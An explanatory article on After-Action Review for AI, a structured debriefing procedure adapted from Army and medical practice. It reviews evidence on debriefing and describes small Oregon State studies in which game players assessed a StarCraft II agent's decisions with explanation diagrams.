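# Debriefing people who judge an AI: does a structured review of its decisions improve their understanding?

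## What it means to debrief someone who is judging an AI

After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) is a procedure for leading a person, called the assessor, through an AI agent's decisions a few at a time, so that the assessor can work out where the agent decides well and where it goes wrong. An agent here is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the procedure from a debriefing method that the US Army has used since the mid-1970s, and tried it on people watching an agent play a strategy game.

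Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, describe an assessor called Pat, a test pilot who has to decide when a human pilot should override a new AI-powered airplane. Pat could ask for the system's accuracy, but that figure wouldn't show where the errors occur. Suppose that 950 of the system's last 1,000 decisions were right, which is an accuracy of 95 per cent. The 50 errors may be scattered across every kind of flying, or they may all come from the 100 landings that the system made in a strong crosswind. In the second case, the system gets half of those landings wrong and everything else right, and a pilot who knew this would take over for crosswind landings and otherwise leave the system alone.

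A finer breakdown of the statistics would help with crosswinds, but Khanna and colleagues are concerned with situations that have no set of correct answers to check against. Only Pat knows how this airplane behaved in that context, and several different responses might have ended well. In their other example, a caregiver who lives far away must decide whether to follow an AI system's advice about what a grandparent needs right now, and an average over other people's grandparents does not settle whether that advice is right.

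One remedy is to show assessors how the system reached its decisions, but Khanna and colleagues point to numerous studies in which people struggled to understand an AI system even with such explanations. They suggest that this is because someone who receives only an explanation still has to devise a way of using it. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) add in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* that two people may reach different verdicts on the same agent purely because they devised different methods. They looked for an existing process that people use to assess other people, with a logical order, a long record of use, and questions that an assessor could answer both during a task and at the end of it, and chose the Army's after-action review.

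### The Army's review and its order of questions

In an after-action review (AAR), the people who took part in an event compare what they intended with what happened, ask why, and record what to do next time.

The Army devised the after action review to replace lectures by umpires. Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, recount how umpires used to judge training battles by eye, estimating the outcome of an assault from such things as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle, the senior umpire lectured the unit on its performance. Soldiers resented the lectures, which also lacked credibility because they rested on opinion. The Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioural science laboratory, started by getting a better record of events. In a system it fielded in 1973, every soldier had a telescope on his rifle and a number on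 his helmet. A soldier who spotted an opponent fired a blank and reported the opponent's number to a controller. That controller passed the number to a controller on the other side, who declared the casualty. During early trials of this kind of simulation, soldiers began meeting of their own accord to work out from the results what had happened.

The institute developed its first AAR methods in the mid-1970s. They also drew partly on the work of S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian who gathered soldiers right after combat in the Second World War and questioned them as a group about what had happened, with no aim of punishing anyone.

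The U.S. Army, in *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), divides the discussion into four parts and puts them in order:

1. Review what was supposed to occur, going by the commander's intent and the training objectives.
2. Establish what happened, from as many viewpoints as feasible, the opposing force's included.
3. Determine what was right or wrong with what happened.
4. Determine how to do the task differently next time.

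A formal review can take weeks to plan and can use terrain models and video. An informal one needs very little. The guide describes a squad reviewing a skirmish using pinecones to represent its members. In both kinds, a facilitator guides the discussion with open-ended questions, and the participants draw the conclusions.

Morrison and Meliza give a fictional case that shows why the order matters. A tank platoon fails to provide covering fire, and the enemy destroys a second platoon as it crosses open ground. The company begins by establishing that the plan implicitly required the first platoon to be in position to fire, and further discussion reveals that it arrived late. The company may then look for better ways to coordinate covering fire with movement, whereas an umpire's critique could easily have stopped at the first platoon's failure to fire.

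The guide also tells leaders to keep the session from becoming a critique, because a critique offers a single viewpoint, dwells on what went wrong, and discourages people from speaking candidly. According to the guide, soldiers learn and remember more when they discover for themselves what happened and why. The session can still include naming errors, since the third part of the discussion covers both errors and strengths, but it must not become about condemning someone. This is doctrine, so the claim about learning needs evidence from elsewhere. The doctrine is still current. In *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), the U.S. Army announced a new circular on planning and conducting AARs.

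AAR/AI adapts a medical version of the Army's AAR. Sawyer and Deering reworked the AAR for clinicians who have just finished treating a simulated patient. Their version has seven steps, whose initials spell DEBRIEF: define the rules of the session, explain what the exercise was meant to teach, benchmark performance against a set standard, review what should have happened, identify what did happen, examine the reasons, and formalize the lessons. Sawyer, Eppich and colleagues (2016), in *More Than One Way to Debrief*, surveyed the formats used in medical simulation. They singled this one out for its explicit review of learning objectives, its performance benchmarks, and the facilitator's disclosure of what he or she had expected to happen, which together let participants compare their performance with a known standard. They also distinguished debriefing, a two-way conversation in which learners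 reflect, from feedback, which goes only from instructor to learner. Their ground rules include a version of the Army's rule that the discussion should focus on improving performance and not on criticizing individuals. By then, no study had objectively compared the formats.

"Debriefing" has two other common meanings, and neither applies here. Psychological debriefing takes people back through a traumatic event soon afterwards in the hope of preventing lasting distress, and its poor results in trials have no bearing on a review of performance. Researchers also debrief the subjects of an experiment when it is over, by telling them what the study was about and owning up to any deception. (The people in AAR/AI experiments are research subjects too, so a researcher might well debrief them in this sense after they have finished reviewing the agent.)

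### The seven steps of AAR/AI

Dodge and colleagues started from the DEBRIEF sequence. The table lists their steps and questions, and shows who does what, as Khanna and colleagues describe it. The facilitator may be a person, a form or software.

| Step | Question | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? | Facilitator |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Facilitator |
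| 3. Review what was supposed to happen (inner loop) | What should happen next? | Facilitator asks, assessor answers |
| 4. Identify what happened (inner loop) | What actually happened? | Assessor |
| 5. Examine why it happened (inner loop) | Why did things happen the way they did? | Assessor, with the agent's explanation |
| 6. Formalize learning from this decision (inner loop) | Would you let the AI make these decisions for you, and what would you change? | Assessor |
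| 7. Formalize learning overall | What went well, what did not, and what could be different next time? | Assessor |

The assessor repeats steps 3 to 6 (the inner loop) for each decision or short run of decisions under review, and does the other steps once. A decision point is a separately reviewable moment when the agent chooses an action.

In Pat's first pass through the loop, the facilitator might pause a recording as the airplane approaches a runway in a gusting wind and ask what should happen next. Pat answers that the airplane should break off and circle round. Committing to an answer at this point lets Pat compare it with what the airplane then does. The recording resumes, the airplane lands, and Pat writes down what it did and a guess at why. Pat sees the system's explanation only after writing this down, and learns that the system had forecast a lull in the wind. Pat then notes whether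 to leave such a landing to the system in future and what a developer ought to change, and the facilitator moves the recording on to the next decision point.

AAR/AI omits the benchmark step of the medical procedure, which fits the premise that nobody has an answer key for decisions like Pat's. The assessor's own view at step 3 of what should happen replaces the benchmark. This makes the procedure usable where no standard exists, but a review can be no better than the assessor's knowledge of flying, caregiving or the game. Dodge and colleagues therefore intend it for experts in the agent's domain, who need not know anything about AI.

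The Oregon State group made two deeper changes to the Army's method. One is that the learner is an individual instead of a team. The Army wants many viewpoints on what happened, and a lone assessor supplies only one. Written notes make up for a little of this loss. In the first study, assessors recorded on index cards whatever they found good, bad or interesting, and Dodge and colleagues suggest that such records could help compare several people's assessments.

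The second change is that the agent under review is not the learner. Soldiers in an AAR discuss their own actions, so they can explain why they arrived late and set out earlier next time. Pat has no inside knowledge of why the airplane landed and has to rely on the agent's explanation at step 5. Pat's conclusions also do not change the agent unless a developer acts on them. The session itself can change only Pat's understanding of the agent and Pat's decisions about when to take over.

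The rule against blame also applies differently after this change, because an agent will not resent criticism and much of the assessor's job is to find fault with it. The debrief keeps the Army's idea that people learn more from what they discover than from a verdict they are given. A facilitator who simply listed the agent's mistakes would be giving Pat feedback, in Sawyer and colleagues' sense of the word.

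### Understanding an agent, finding its faults and relying on it

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works. Dodge and colleagues describe mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and that help them predict what a system will do. An explanation is information shown to the assessor about how the agent reached a decision, and it is meant to improve the assessor's mental model. In the controlled experiment, the explanation was a diagram of futures the agent had considered, showing its possible moves, the opponent's likely replies, the resulting positions, and an estimated chance of winning.

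Khanna and colleagues take their definition of a fault from software engineering, where a failure is incorrect behaviour that a user can see and a fault is its underlying cause. For an AI agent, they count as a failure any visible decision that falls short of the assessor's own standards, and the fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it. One fault they found in their game-playing agent was a prediction that the health of a player's base would rise over time, which cannot happen in the game. A fault does not always cause a failure, because an agent can reason badly and still choose well by luck. An assessor who looks only at the choices will then have no reason to suspect a fault.

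Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's decisions when they are right and overriding them when they are wrong. An assessor can fail at this by trusting the agent in too many situations or by rejecting good decisions along with bad ones.

Understanding an agent, finding its faults and knowing when to rely on it are separate achievements. In an invented example, an autopilot steers around thunderstorms but treats every storm as if it were standing still. One test pilot watches twenty flights through slow-moving weather and learns to predict each turn correctly. She has a serviceable mental model but has missed the fault, because it makes no visible difference in slow weather. A colleague studies the autopilot's forecast map, sees that it shows a storm in the same spot an hour later, and reports the error. He then refuses to use the autopilot at all, even under clear skies, where it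 flies better than he does. Appropriate reliance would mean taking over near fast-moving storms and leaving the autopilot on for the rest of the flight.

The first pilot arguably did not really understand the autopilot, since a complete mental model would include its mistake about storms. But nobody's model of a complicated system is complete, and a test based only on predictions will not reveal the gap until the weather changes. The conclusions a study can support therefore depend on what it measures. Khanna and colleagues begin by asking when someone would let an AI agent decide for them, and then measure how many of the agent's known faults people found. Finding faults, as the colleague with the forecast map did, is plausibly a step towards knowing when to rely on the agent.

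The procedure also changed in the same direction. In the first AAR/AI study, step 6 included a question about whether assessors would let the AI make these decisions on their behalf. The second study dropped that question and kept only the one about what changes they would make. The controlled experiment likewise included a question about changes in the agent's decisions.

There is little direct evidence on any of this. Debriefs of people have been studied extensively, but there are only a few studies of AAR/AI, most of them from the Oregon State group. Dodge and colleagues ran two qualitative studies with 11 and 22 participants, and Khanna and colleagues followed with an experiment on 65, which they call the first quantitative evaluation of how effective people are with the process. All three studies used a custom game built in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, and participants who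 knew such games but had not studied AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of agent, or about assessors with as much at stake as a test pilot.

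## What debriefing does for people who review human performance

The Oregon State researchers borrowed a debriefing procedure that trainers had used on people for decades, and there is fairly good evidence that it helps them. Most of that evidence comes from soldiers, clinicians and students who reviewed their own performance and then tried to improve it. Pat, the test pilot, reviews an airplane's decisions to judge the airplane, so those results may not carry over.

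### The pooled results

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, gathered studies that measured performance before and after a debrief. Because "debrief" is used loosely, they required that participants work things out for themselves, that the purpose be to improve performance rather than to judge it, that the discussion concern particular events, and that the information come from more than one source. (For someone reviewing alone, a video recording can be the other source.) A coach who tells people how to improve is not running a debrief by this definition. Of 1,561 references, 31 studies qualified, with 46 separate samples and 2,136 participants, where some teams were counted as single participants.

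The studies measured performance in many ways, including game scores, hospital records and expert ratings. To average the results, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli converted each one to a standardised effect size (*d*). This is the difference between the average scores with and without debriefing, divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how spread out they are).

The average *d* was 0.67. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed participant would outscore about 75 per cent of those who had no debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25 per cent improvement. Their percentages match the rise in percentile rank that each *d* implies, here from the 50th percentile to the 75th, so scores did not necessarily go up by a quarter.

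Three samples had very large effects, of 2.83, 3.81 and 4.71. Without them the average falls to 0.54, with an 80 per cent credibility interval of 0.35 to 0.73, meaning that the true effect should lie in that range in about eight settings out of ten. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found nothing in the three studies' methods or subject matter to explain the large effects, and they put more weight on the full set. But effects vary far more across the full set of 46 samples, where the same interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.5 and so includes debriefs that do slight harm. The three samples include only about 5 per cent of the participants, so 0.54 is probably the better guide to an ordinary debrief.

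| Samples | Number of samples | Average *d* | Average *d* without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Teams debriefed together | 16 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Individuals | 23 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Highly structured debrief | 13 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Moderately structured debrief | 18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real task | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The row for individuals is encouraging for AAR/AI, which works with one assessor at a time. The rows on structure are less encouraging. Highly structured debriefs did better than moderately structured ones in the full set, but the advantage almost disappears without the outliers, and only one study used a debrief with no structure. Facilitated debriefs also did better, though very few samples lacked a facilitator. The meta-analysis mainly compares having a debrief with not having one, and it gives little reason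 to think that seven fixed steps work better than a looser conversation.

Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some debriefed teams may have been better to begin with. The average *d* was 1.07 in studies that relied on subjective ratings and 0.58 in those with objective measures. Raters who know who was debriefed may well be generous. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found only two unpublished studies. They checked whether journals had favoured positive results and found no sign of it, but this does not rule it out.

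All of these outcomes measure performance, so they don't show whether participants understood the task better afterwards. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list that as an open question, and suggest that debriefs might work by building shared mental models, raising people's confidence, or giving them clearer goals. More recently, *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics* (Keiser and Arthur, 2022) examined which features of the task and the training strengthen or weaken the effect of debriefs.

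### Soldiers who reviewed their successes

One experiment measured both performance and mental models. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, studied an elite Israel Defense Forces unit with a strong tradition of reviewing its exercises. In basic training, its commanders asked recruits about their failures and mostly skipped what had gone well. Ellis and Davidi thought this wasted information. People look for causes after a failure without prompting, but they seldom ask why something worked, even though a success may owe much to luck or include errors that happened not to matter.

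The 98 participants, all men aged 18 to 20, belonged to two companies taking the same navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and then walked it alone for several hours, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible without looking at the map. The unit's usual scoring gave 45 per cent of the marks for points reached accurately, 45 per cent for pace and 10 per cent for not looking at the map.

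After a first week of ordinary training, Company A continued to review only failures, while Company B began to review successes as well. In both companies, each soldier spent about 15 minutes with an experienced commander after every exercise. Commanders in Company A went through the route asking about problems, and finished by asking the soldier for three things to improve. Commanders in Company B also asked which decisions had led to the good stretches, and the soldier's three closing points could include things to keep. Davidi observed and timed the reviews. The two companies spent almost the same time on them, so extra attention does not explain the result.

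Both companies improved during the second week. Their average scores did not differ significantly, but Company B's scores rose more steeply. Ellis and Davidi count this as confirming their hypothesis, but the result, F(1, 74) = 3.795, falls slightly short of the value of about 3.97 needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. They also had to assign whole companies to each kind of review. The army had placed recruits in the companies at random, which makes the companies more comparable, but Company B trained a week later under different commanders, and either difference could have produced the steeper rise. Because the army refused to let any company go without a review, the experiment cannot show what reviewing adds to practice alone.

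To study mental models, Ellis and Davidi picked ten soldiers at random from each company and interviewed them three times, for about 90 minutes each time. Each soldier chose one success and one failure from the week and gave every reason he could think of for each. The researchers turned his account into a map, with a node for each cause and an arrow for each link, and counted the nodes and arrows. For example, too little time to study led to the wrong route, which led to missed points. At first, soldiers in both companies had richer maps of their failures than of their successes. The gap closed gradually in the later interviews.

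However, a map with more causes isn't necessarily more accurate. The count includes every cause a soldier names, whether or not it affected the outcome, and an assessor could likewise finish a review with a detailed but mistaken account of an agent. The case for reviewing successes still seems to apply to AI, perhaps more strongly than to soldiers, because an agent's good decisions can hide faults too.

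### When the review turns into a lecture

Army doctrine tells leaders to ask questions and let soldiers find the answers. In 2006, researchers working for the Army checked whether trainers at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, were doing this. *After Action Reviews* (Salter and Klein, 2007) compares 40 reviews of platoons and companies with the Army's written guide. The researchers watched 34 of these reviews on video.

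The trainers knew the steps, and some ran excellent reviews. Many of the others lectured because they felt they had to get through their prepared slides. One had chosen detainee operations as a topic and kept discussing it after the unit said it had taken no detainees. Another urged soldiers to use his inspection checklist even though they told him they already had one. Trainers also answered their own questions when nobody spoke, or called on the platoon leader first, after which the lower ranks stopped volunteering. Experience did not seem to solve these problems, since some of the longest-serving trainers had the same trouble as the novices.

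Salter and Klein also cite Downs, Johnson and Fallesen, who counted 1,959 comments and 354 questions from leaders in six taped reviews of command-group training. Units participated most when the leader asked the most questions. The best trainers at Fort Polk waited out silences and called on the most junior soldiers first. After a weapon went off by accident, one of these trainers asked the unit what it had learned. The discussion revealed that the soldier involved had had very little training on that weapon, so the platoon leader decided to cross-train everyone.

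Nobody at Fort Polk measured what the units learned. The belief that lecturing did damage rests on doctrine and on the observers' impression that soldiers paid less attention once it began. Cuper, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Evaluation and Outcomes of a Novel AAR Scoring Methodology*, went a little further by scoring 63 short reviews that small teams of military medics held after treating a simulated patient. Reviews tended to score higher overall when the facilitator asked better open-ended questions, and question quality accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the overall score. But the same raters gave both scores, so a good general impression of a review could have raised both. The scores also measure how good the review looked, not what the medics learned.

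The medics' reviews scored worst on carrying lessons forward, with facilitators and trainees both averaging 1.4 out of 5 for working out what to change in future. *Experiential Learning as a Solution to a Familiar Army Problem*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, describes a similar problem in which units write down their lessons, nobody reads them, new people arrive, and the next exercise goes much like the last.

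These failures matter for AAR/AI because its seven steps are also only a plan for a session. A facilitator with a favourite theory about the agent can lecture an assessor just as a trainer lectures a platoon. Using a printed form instead avoids the lecturing, but assessors may then have to answer the same questions at every decision point, whether or not they fit. The trainer's slides on detainees had roughly the same problem.

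### Reviewing somebody else's decisions

Unlike a soldier who discovers that he misjudged a stretch of the route and can correct the mistake the next day, Pat cannot correct the airplane. Whether debriefing is still likely to help Pat depends on why it helps anyone. Ellis and Davidi name three functions of a review: it makes people explain what happened, has them check their version against someone else's, and gives them feedback.

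The benefit of explaining probably carries over in part. Pat can't draw on memories of making the decisions, but producing an explanation may be useful whatever it is about. Ellis and Davidi cite a review by Webb of 19 studies in which achievement correlated more strongly with giving detailed explanations than with receiving them. That would be a reason to have Pat write down a guess before seeing the system's own account. But this is only a correlation, and people who already understand something can also explain it better.

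Checking one's version of events against another carries over better to judging an AI. Ellis and Davidi are concerned with hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome affects how people see what led up to it. Managers who know that a decision turned out well tend to call it a good decision, and an assessor who has just watched a smooth landing could make the same error. AAR/AI guards against this in a way that an ordinary review of past events does not, because Pat says what should happen before the recording goes on.

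The analogy is much weaker for feedback. The soldier learns after a navigation exercise how many points he reached, while Pat learns what the airplane did and whether it matched Pat's own view. If Pat wanted to circle round and the airplane landed, the review may not show which choice was right. An assessor could go through the loop twenty times and become surer of a wrong opinion about the agent.

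The sessions also differ in purpose. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli exclude reviews that aim mainly at evaluation, but an assessor is there to evaluate the agent. Part of their reason is that people being judged become defensive and share less, which does not apply to an airplane. They also draw on research into job appraisals, which finds that raters are typically less accurate when they know that administrative decisions depend on their ratings. Pat's conclusions may well decide how an airline uses the system. Raters may shade their judgements mainly to spare colleagues, a motive Pat does not have, but pressure to approve an expensive product could have a similar effect.

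The nearest human counterpart to an assessor is a learner who did not act, such as a trainee who watches colleagues treat the patient in a medical simulation and then joins the debrief. In *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance* (2010), Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues tested a related arrangement with 112 students in Tel Aviv. Each student played a business simulation for 15 minutes, trying to win as much of a beer market as possible. The students were then randomly assigned to spend ten minutes reviewing their own game with the experimenter, watching a film of the experimenter reviewing another player's game, or taking a break. Afterward, they played again, starting from a different city.

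Average market share rose from 2.2 to 5.8 per cent after a personal review, from 2.1 to 5.0 per cent after the film, and from 1.5 to 3.2 per cent after the break. After adjusting for first scores and some other differences, the personal-review and film groups combined improved significantly more than the break group. The two review groups did not differ significantly from each other, but when each was compared separately with the break group, only the personal-review group improved significantly more. The film may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show that it did.

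Ellis and colleagues had expected that watching another person's mistakes might make it easier to see where they came from, because viewers have no need to excuse them. The results do not isolate this effect. The personal review worked best for students who had been confident at the outset, while the film's effect did not depend on confidence. Ellis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that students in the personal review had to judge their own moves, with nobody telling them which were right. If so, AAR/AI may also work better for confident assessors, since they must make a judgement at every step.

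The viewers' situation still differed from Pat's. They had all just played the game, so they could compare the discussion with their own mistakes. They answered no questions, and they saw only the conversation about the other player's game, not the game itself. Most importantly, Ellis and colleagues scored them on how well they went on to play. A student could become a much better player by watching the film without knowing whether the man in it was any good. Pat has to learn when the airplane can be trusted to land, so a review that only made Pat better at landing would fail.

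Some of the pooled results suggest that the benefits of a review do not easily extend beyond its subject. When teams discussed how to improve as a team, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an average *d* of 1.20 for team performance but 0.41 for the performance of individual members. Without two of the three outliers, the team figure drops to 0.55, so the true gap may be modest. These individual members had also taken part in the performance under review, unlike people who judge an AI's decisions.

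An AI agent may also be harder to understand than another person. A student watching the film could fill the gaps by imagining what they would have thought in the other player's place. An assessor who tries this with an AI agent is likely to miss an error like the StarCraft agent's forecast of rising base health, because few people who know the game would think of it. In a platoon's review, by contrast, the soldiers can ask each other about any strange ideas.

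## The first reviews of an AI agent: two small studies with game players

The researchers could show assessors a diagram of the futures the Oregon State agent had considered, although nobody could question it about its ideas as soldiers question each other. The researchers chose this kind of agent after an earlier experiment with a simpler game, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. In that experiment, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions and tried each time to predict the next one. One group saw a map of where the agent's attention fell, another saw bars for the rewards it expected, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the people who saw both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than those who saw none. In every group, how well people predicted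 the next move varied widely from one decision to another, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent understanding of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game. The agent was model-free, meaning that it scored each available action and took the highest-scoring one. The researchers therefore built a new game and a model-based agent, which predicts the results of its actions and so gives assessors those predictions to examine as well.

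### The game and the agent

Tug of War is a two-player game that runs on StarCraft II. The map has two lanes, top and bottom, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. A player wins by destroying either of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

A round lasts 30 seconds. At the decision point just before each round, both players choose what to buy without seeing each other's choice. They mostly buy buildings, each of which sends out one fighter every round. The fighters march down their lane and attack whatever they meet, and the players cannot steer them. Of the three kinds of fighter, marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. A marine building costs 50 minerals (the game's money), a baneling building 75 and an immortal building 200. Players receive 100 minerals a round, plus 75 for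 each pylon they have bought, up to three. They can add buildings in only one lane at each decision point.

A player with only 200 minerals has 21 possible purchases, not counting pylons. Later in the game there can be tens of thousands, according to *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The agent handles this with three learned components. The first predicts the state of the game one round later, given what each player buys. The second ranks the possible purchases so the agent can ignore most of them. The third estimates the chance of winning from any state.

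In the version Lam and colleagues describe, the agent takes its 20 most promising purchases, pairs each with 10 of the opponent's, and predicts the result of every pair. From each of these 200 states, it looks one more round ahead, pairing 5 of its own purchases with 3 of the opponent's. It then estimates its chance of winning from each of the 3,000 resulting states, all one minute into the future.

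It then works backwards, assuming that the opponent will do whatever hurts it most. Suppose that buying marines would give the agent a 70 per cent chance of winning against one reply and 40 per cent against another, while buying banelings would give it 60 and 55 per cent. The agent buys banelings, because their worst case is better. (A real opponent chooses at the same moment and can't reply to a purchase it hasn't seen, so this is an approximation.)

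The agent learned to play over two days, mainly by competing against earlier versions of itself, and Lam and colleagues thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game. It also learned to predict how the game would unfold. A chess program can calculate exactly how a move changes the board, but this agent has to estimate the outcome of a fight between marines and immortals in which damage varies at random. Its predictions can therefore be wrong in ways that an assessor can see.

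### One pass through the review

Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) reported the first study in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, and Dodge and colleagues extended the report a year later. The participants were 11 Oregon State students who knew real-time strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. Only 46 per cent had at least ten hours' experience of such games, which is not much for a procedure that relies on the assessor's knowledge of the domain.

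Each student spent up to two hours alone with a researcher, who acted as facilitator. After a half-hour introduction, they went through a recording of a game with 22 decision points. Pilot sessions had shown that there wasn't time to review them all, so the facilitator stopped only at every third one and at the last. This gave eight reviews of at most five to seven minutes each.

A pass through the inner loop began with the recording paused. The facilitator asked, "What do you think should happen in the next three rounds?" The student answered and then watched the three rounds. The facilitator then asked, "Could you briefly explain what actually happened in these past three rounds?" and "Why do you think the rounds happened the way they did?"

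The student then wrote down anything good, bad or interesting on an index card. The researchers borrowed these categories from StarCraft commentators, who had sorted another AI player's moves the same way. One student said the cards made it possible to go back later and see what mistakes there had been.

The facilitator waited until this point to hand over the agent's explanation, a printed diagram for the most recent round. The diagram began with the current state of the game and the agent's estimated chance of winning. Below these, it showed the agent's four best purchases, the opponent's four best replies to the first of them, and the state the agent expected a round later. It then repeated this sequence for a second round. At the last decision point of the game, the agent's estimated chance of winning was only about 16 per cent. The facilitator asked the student to think aloud about why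 the agent had acted as it did.

The facilitator ended the pass by asking whether the student would let the AI make these decisions on their behalf, what changes would improve the decisions, and whether the student would let the AI make this whole category of decisions. A student could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the last, since one good purchase of immortals doesn't show that the agent generally buys them at the right time.

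### What the students gained

At the end, the facilitator asked each student whether the questions had helped them understand and assess the AI. Many said yes, often because the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. One said that the review "definitely directed me towards what I should be paying attention to". The only student who found it unhelpful said they already understood the AI because of their experience with similar games. One student found parts of the review repetitive, and another felt they could remember events without writing them down.

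These answers are mildly encouraging, but the students gave them to the person who had just questioned them for 50 minutes. A student can also feel organised and still misunderstand the agent.

To get beyond opinions, Mai and colleagues sorted the students' remarks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that teachers use to describe how far a learner has got with a subject. It has six levels:

1. Remembering: recalling information correctly.
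2. Understanding: grasping what the information means.
3. Applying: using it.
4. Analysing: seeing patterns and drawing inferences.
5. Evaluating: taking a position and justifying it.
6. Creating: producing a new point of view.

Predicting that the agent would probably buy another baneling to counter the marines counted as the first level. Blaming the agent's troubles on overinvestment in banelings in the top lane, and explaining why they were failing against marines there, counted as the fifth level, "evaluating". Suggesting that the agent should save a few minerals every round, instead of saving them all in a single round, counted as the sixth, "creating". All 11 students reached "evaluating" at least once, and all but one reached "creating".

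The students had no training in AI, but the review itself asks for remarks of this kind. A student who explains why he would not let the AI decide for him is evaluating, and one who proposes a change to its purchases is creating. Mai and colleagues link the question about letting the AI decide to the fifth level. Nobody tested the students beforehand, and a keen player might well criticise an opponent's purchases within minutes of seeing the game, even without a facilitator. The levels also classify remarks by kind, not by whether they are right, so a well-argued but mistaken verdict on the banelings would still count as evaluating.

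The researchers also classified the students' remarks using a list, drawn from work by Lim and Dey, of the kinds of information people want about a computer system. "Inputs" are what the system works from, "outputs" are what it produces, "model" is how it works inside, and "how to" is how to get a different result. The table gives the most common kinds for each question.

| Question | Classified remarks | Most common kinds |
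|---|---|---|
| What should happen in the next three rounds? | 122 | What could happen (58%), inputs (20%) |
| What actually happened? | 186 | Outputs (40%), inputs (28%) |
| Why did the rounds happen that way? | 131 | Why it did (24%), model (24%), outputs (23%) |
| Why did the AI do what it did? (after the diagram) | 197 | Inputs (30%), why it did (28%), outputs (18%) |
| What changes would improve the decisions? | 114 | How to (49%), inputs (33%) |

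Mai and colleagues count this variety as a strength, since looking at a problem from several angles can help people solve it. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the answers match the questions partly because of the wording, since most people who are asked why something happened will talk about why. The questions may still be worth asking, because two of them make assessors think about why the AI acted as it did, even if they wouldn't have done so unprompted. Dodge and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced players, judging a StarCraft AI without a set procedure, were more interested in what was happening than in why.

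Only 5 of the 750 remarks concerned why the agent had *not* done something. The questions did not cover this, although an assessor who expected the agent to buy immortals would have good reason to wonder why it didn't. Only 10 remarks counted as judgements, but the table omits the answers about letting the AI decide, where judgements would be most likely.

Seven students were content with the size of the diagram, three wanted a larger diagram and one wanted a smaller one. One student asked for every possible action and outcome, and another wanted to see the purchase that the agent rated worst as well as those it rated best. Including the worst purchase would be useful, because the diagram showed only the four purchases that the agent rated best, and an agent that misjudges its options may leave the right one off.

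Several students also wondered where the estimated chances of winning came from. The diagram could not show this, because each estimate is the output of a neural network. Two students with more experience of strategy games were particularly critical. One looked at a baneling that scored higher than a marine and said that there was "clearly a better answer". The student may have been right, since the agent was doing badly in this game. But when an agent plays better than most people, a person's disagreement with it is weaker evidence of a fault than this student seemed to think.

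### A plan that the diagram could not have shown

Some students became sure of things they had no way of knowing. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the opponent's bottom base. Another explained the growing number of troops in the bottom lane as "a whole game plan from the beginning". The agent looked only two rounds ahead, so its diagram could not have contained a plan for the whole game, and Mai and colleagues doubted whether the agent had one.

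This idea is understandable. The agent builds a new set of possible futures at every decision point, but if the bottom lane keeps looking like the better investment, it will keep buying there, and 20 such purchases in a row will look like a campaign. A student who believes the agent is following a campaign may predict its purchases well until circumstances change. A human player with a plan might persist with it after a setback, whereas this agent could switch lanes as soon as it estimated that the other lane was better.

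The review may even encourage the error. A facilitator who asks why three rounds went as they did is asking the student to connect them, and a long-term plan is an easy way to do so. The student sees the diagram only after giving an explanation, and nothing in it plainly contradicts a plan. The error could be dangerous for an assessor like Pat, the test pilot, because someone who believes the airplane is carrying out a planned approach to the runway may wait too long to take over.

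A cheap precaution would be to tell assessors at the outset how far ahead the agent looks, and to repeat it on every diagram.

### Shallow and deep diagrams

For Study Two, Dodge and colleagues replaced the paper diagrams with software and recruited 22 more students on the same terms. All of these students went through the review, in sessions of up to five people, and wrote their answers instead of speaking them. They reviewed seven decision points from a game that the agent won at decision point 37. The researchers chose these seven because they strongly affected the outcome. At each one, the students had four minutes to predict what should happen. They then watched the recording, spent two minutes on the diagram and had another four minutes for the remaining questions.

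The researchers randomly gave 11 students a shallow diagram and 11 a deep one. The shallow diagram showed the current state of the game, the agent's five best purchases and a value for each, imitating what a model-free agent could offer. The deep diagram added the opponent's strongest reply to each purchase, the state the agent expected to result, and the same information for one more round. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions, so any difference between them should come from the diagrams or the students.

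Dodge and colleagues then looked for "explanation-informed statements", meaning written remarks about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the diagram. They excluded remarks that a student could have made just by watching the game.

| Kind of statement | Shallow diagram | Deep diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reports what the diagram shows | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion about the agent or judges the explanation | 9 | 16 |
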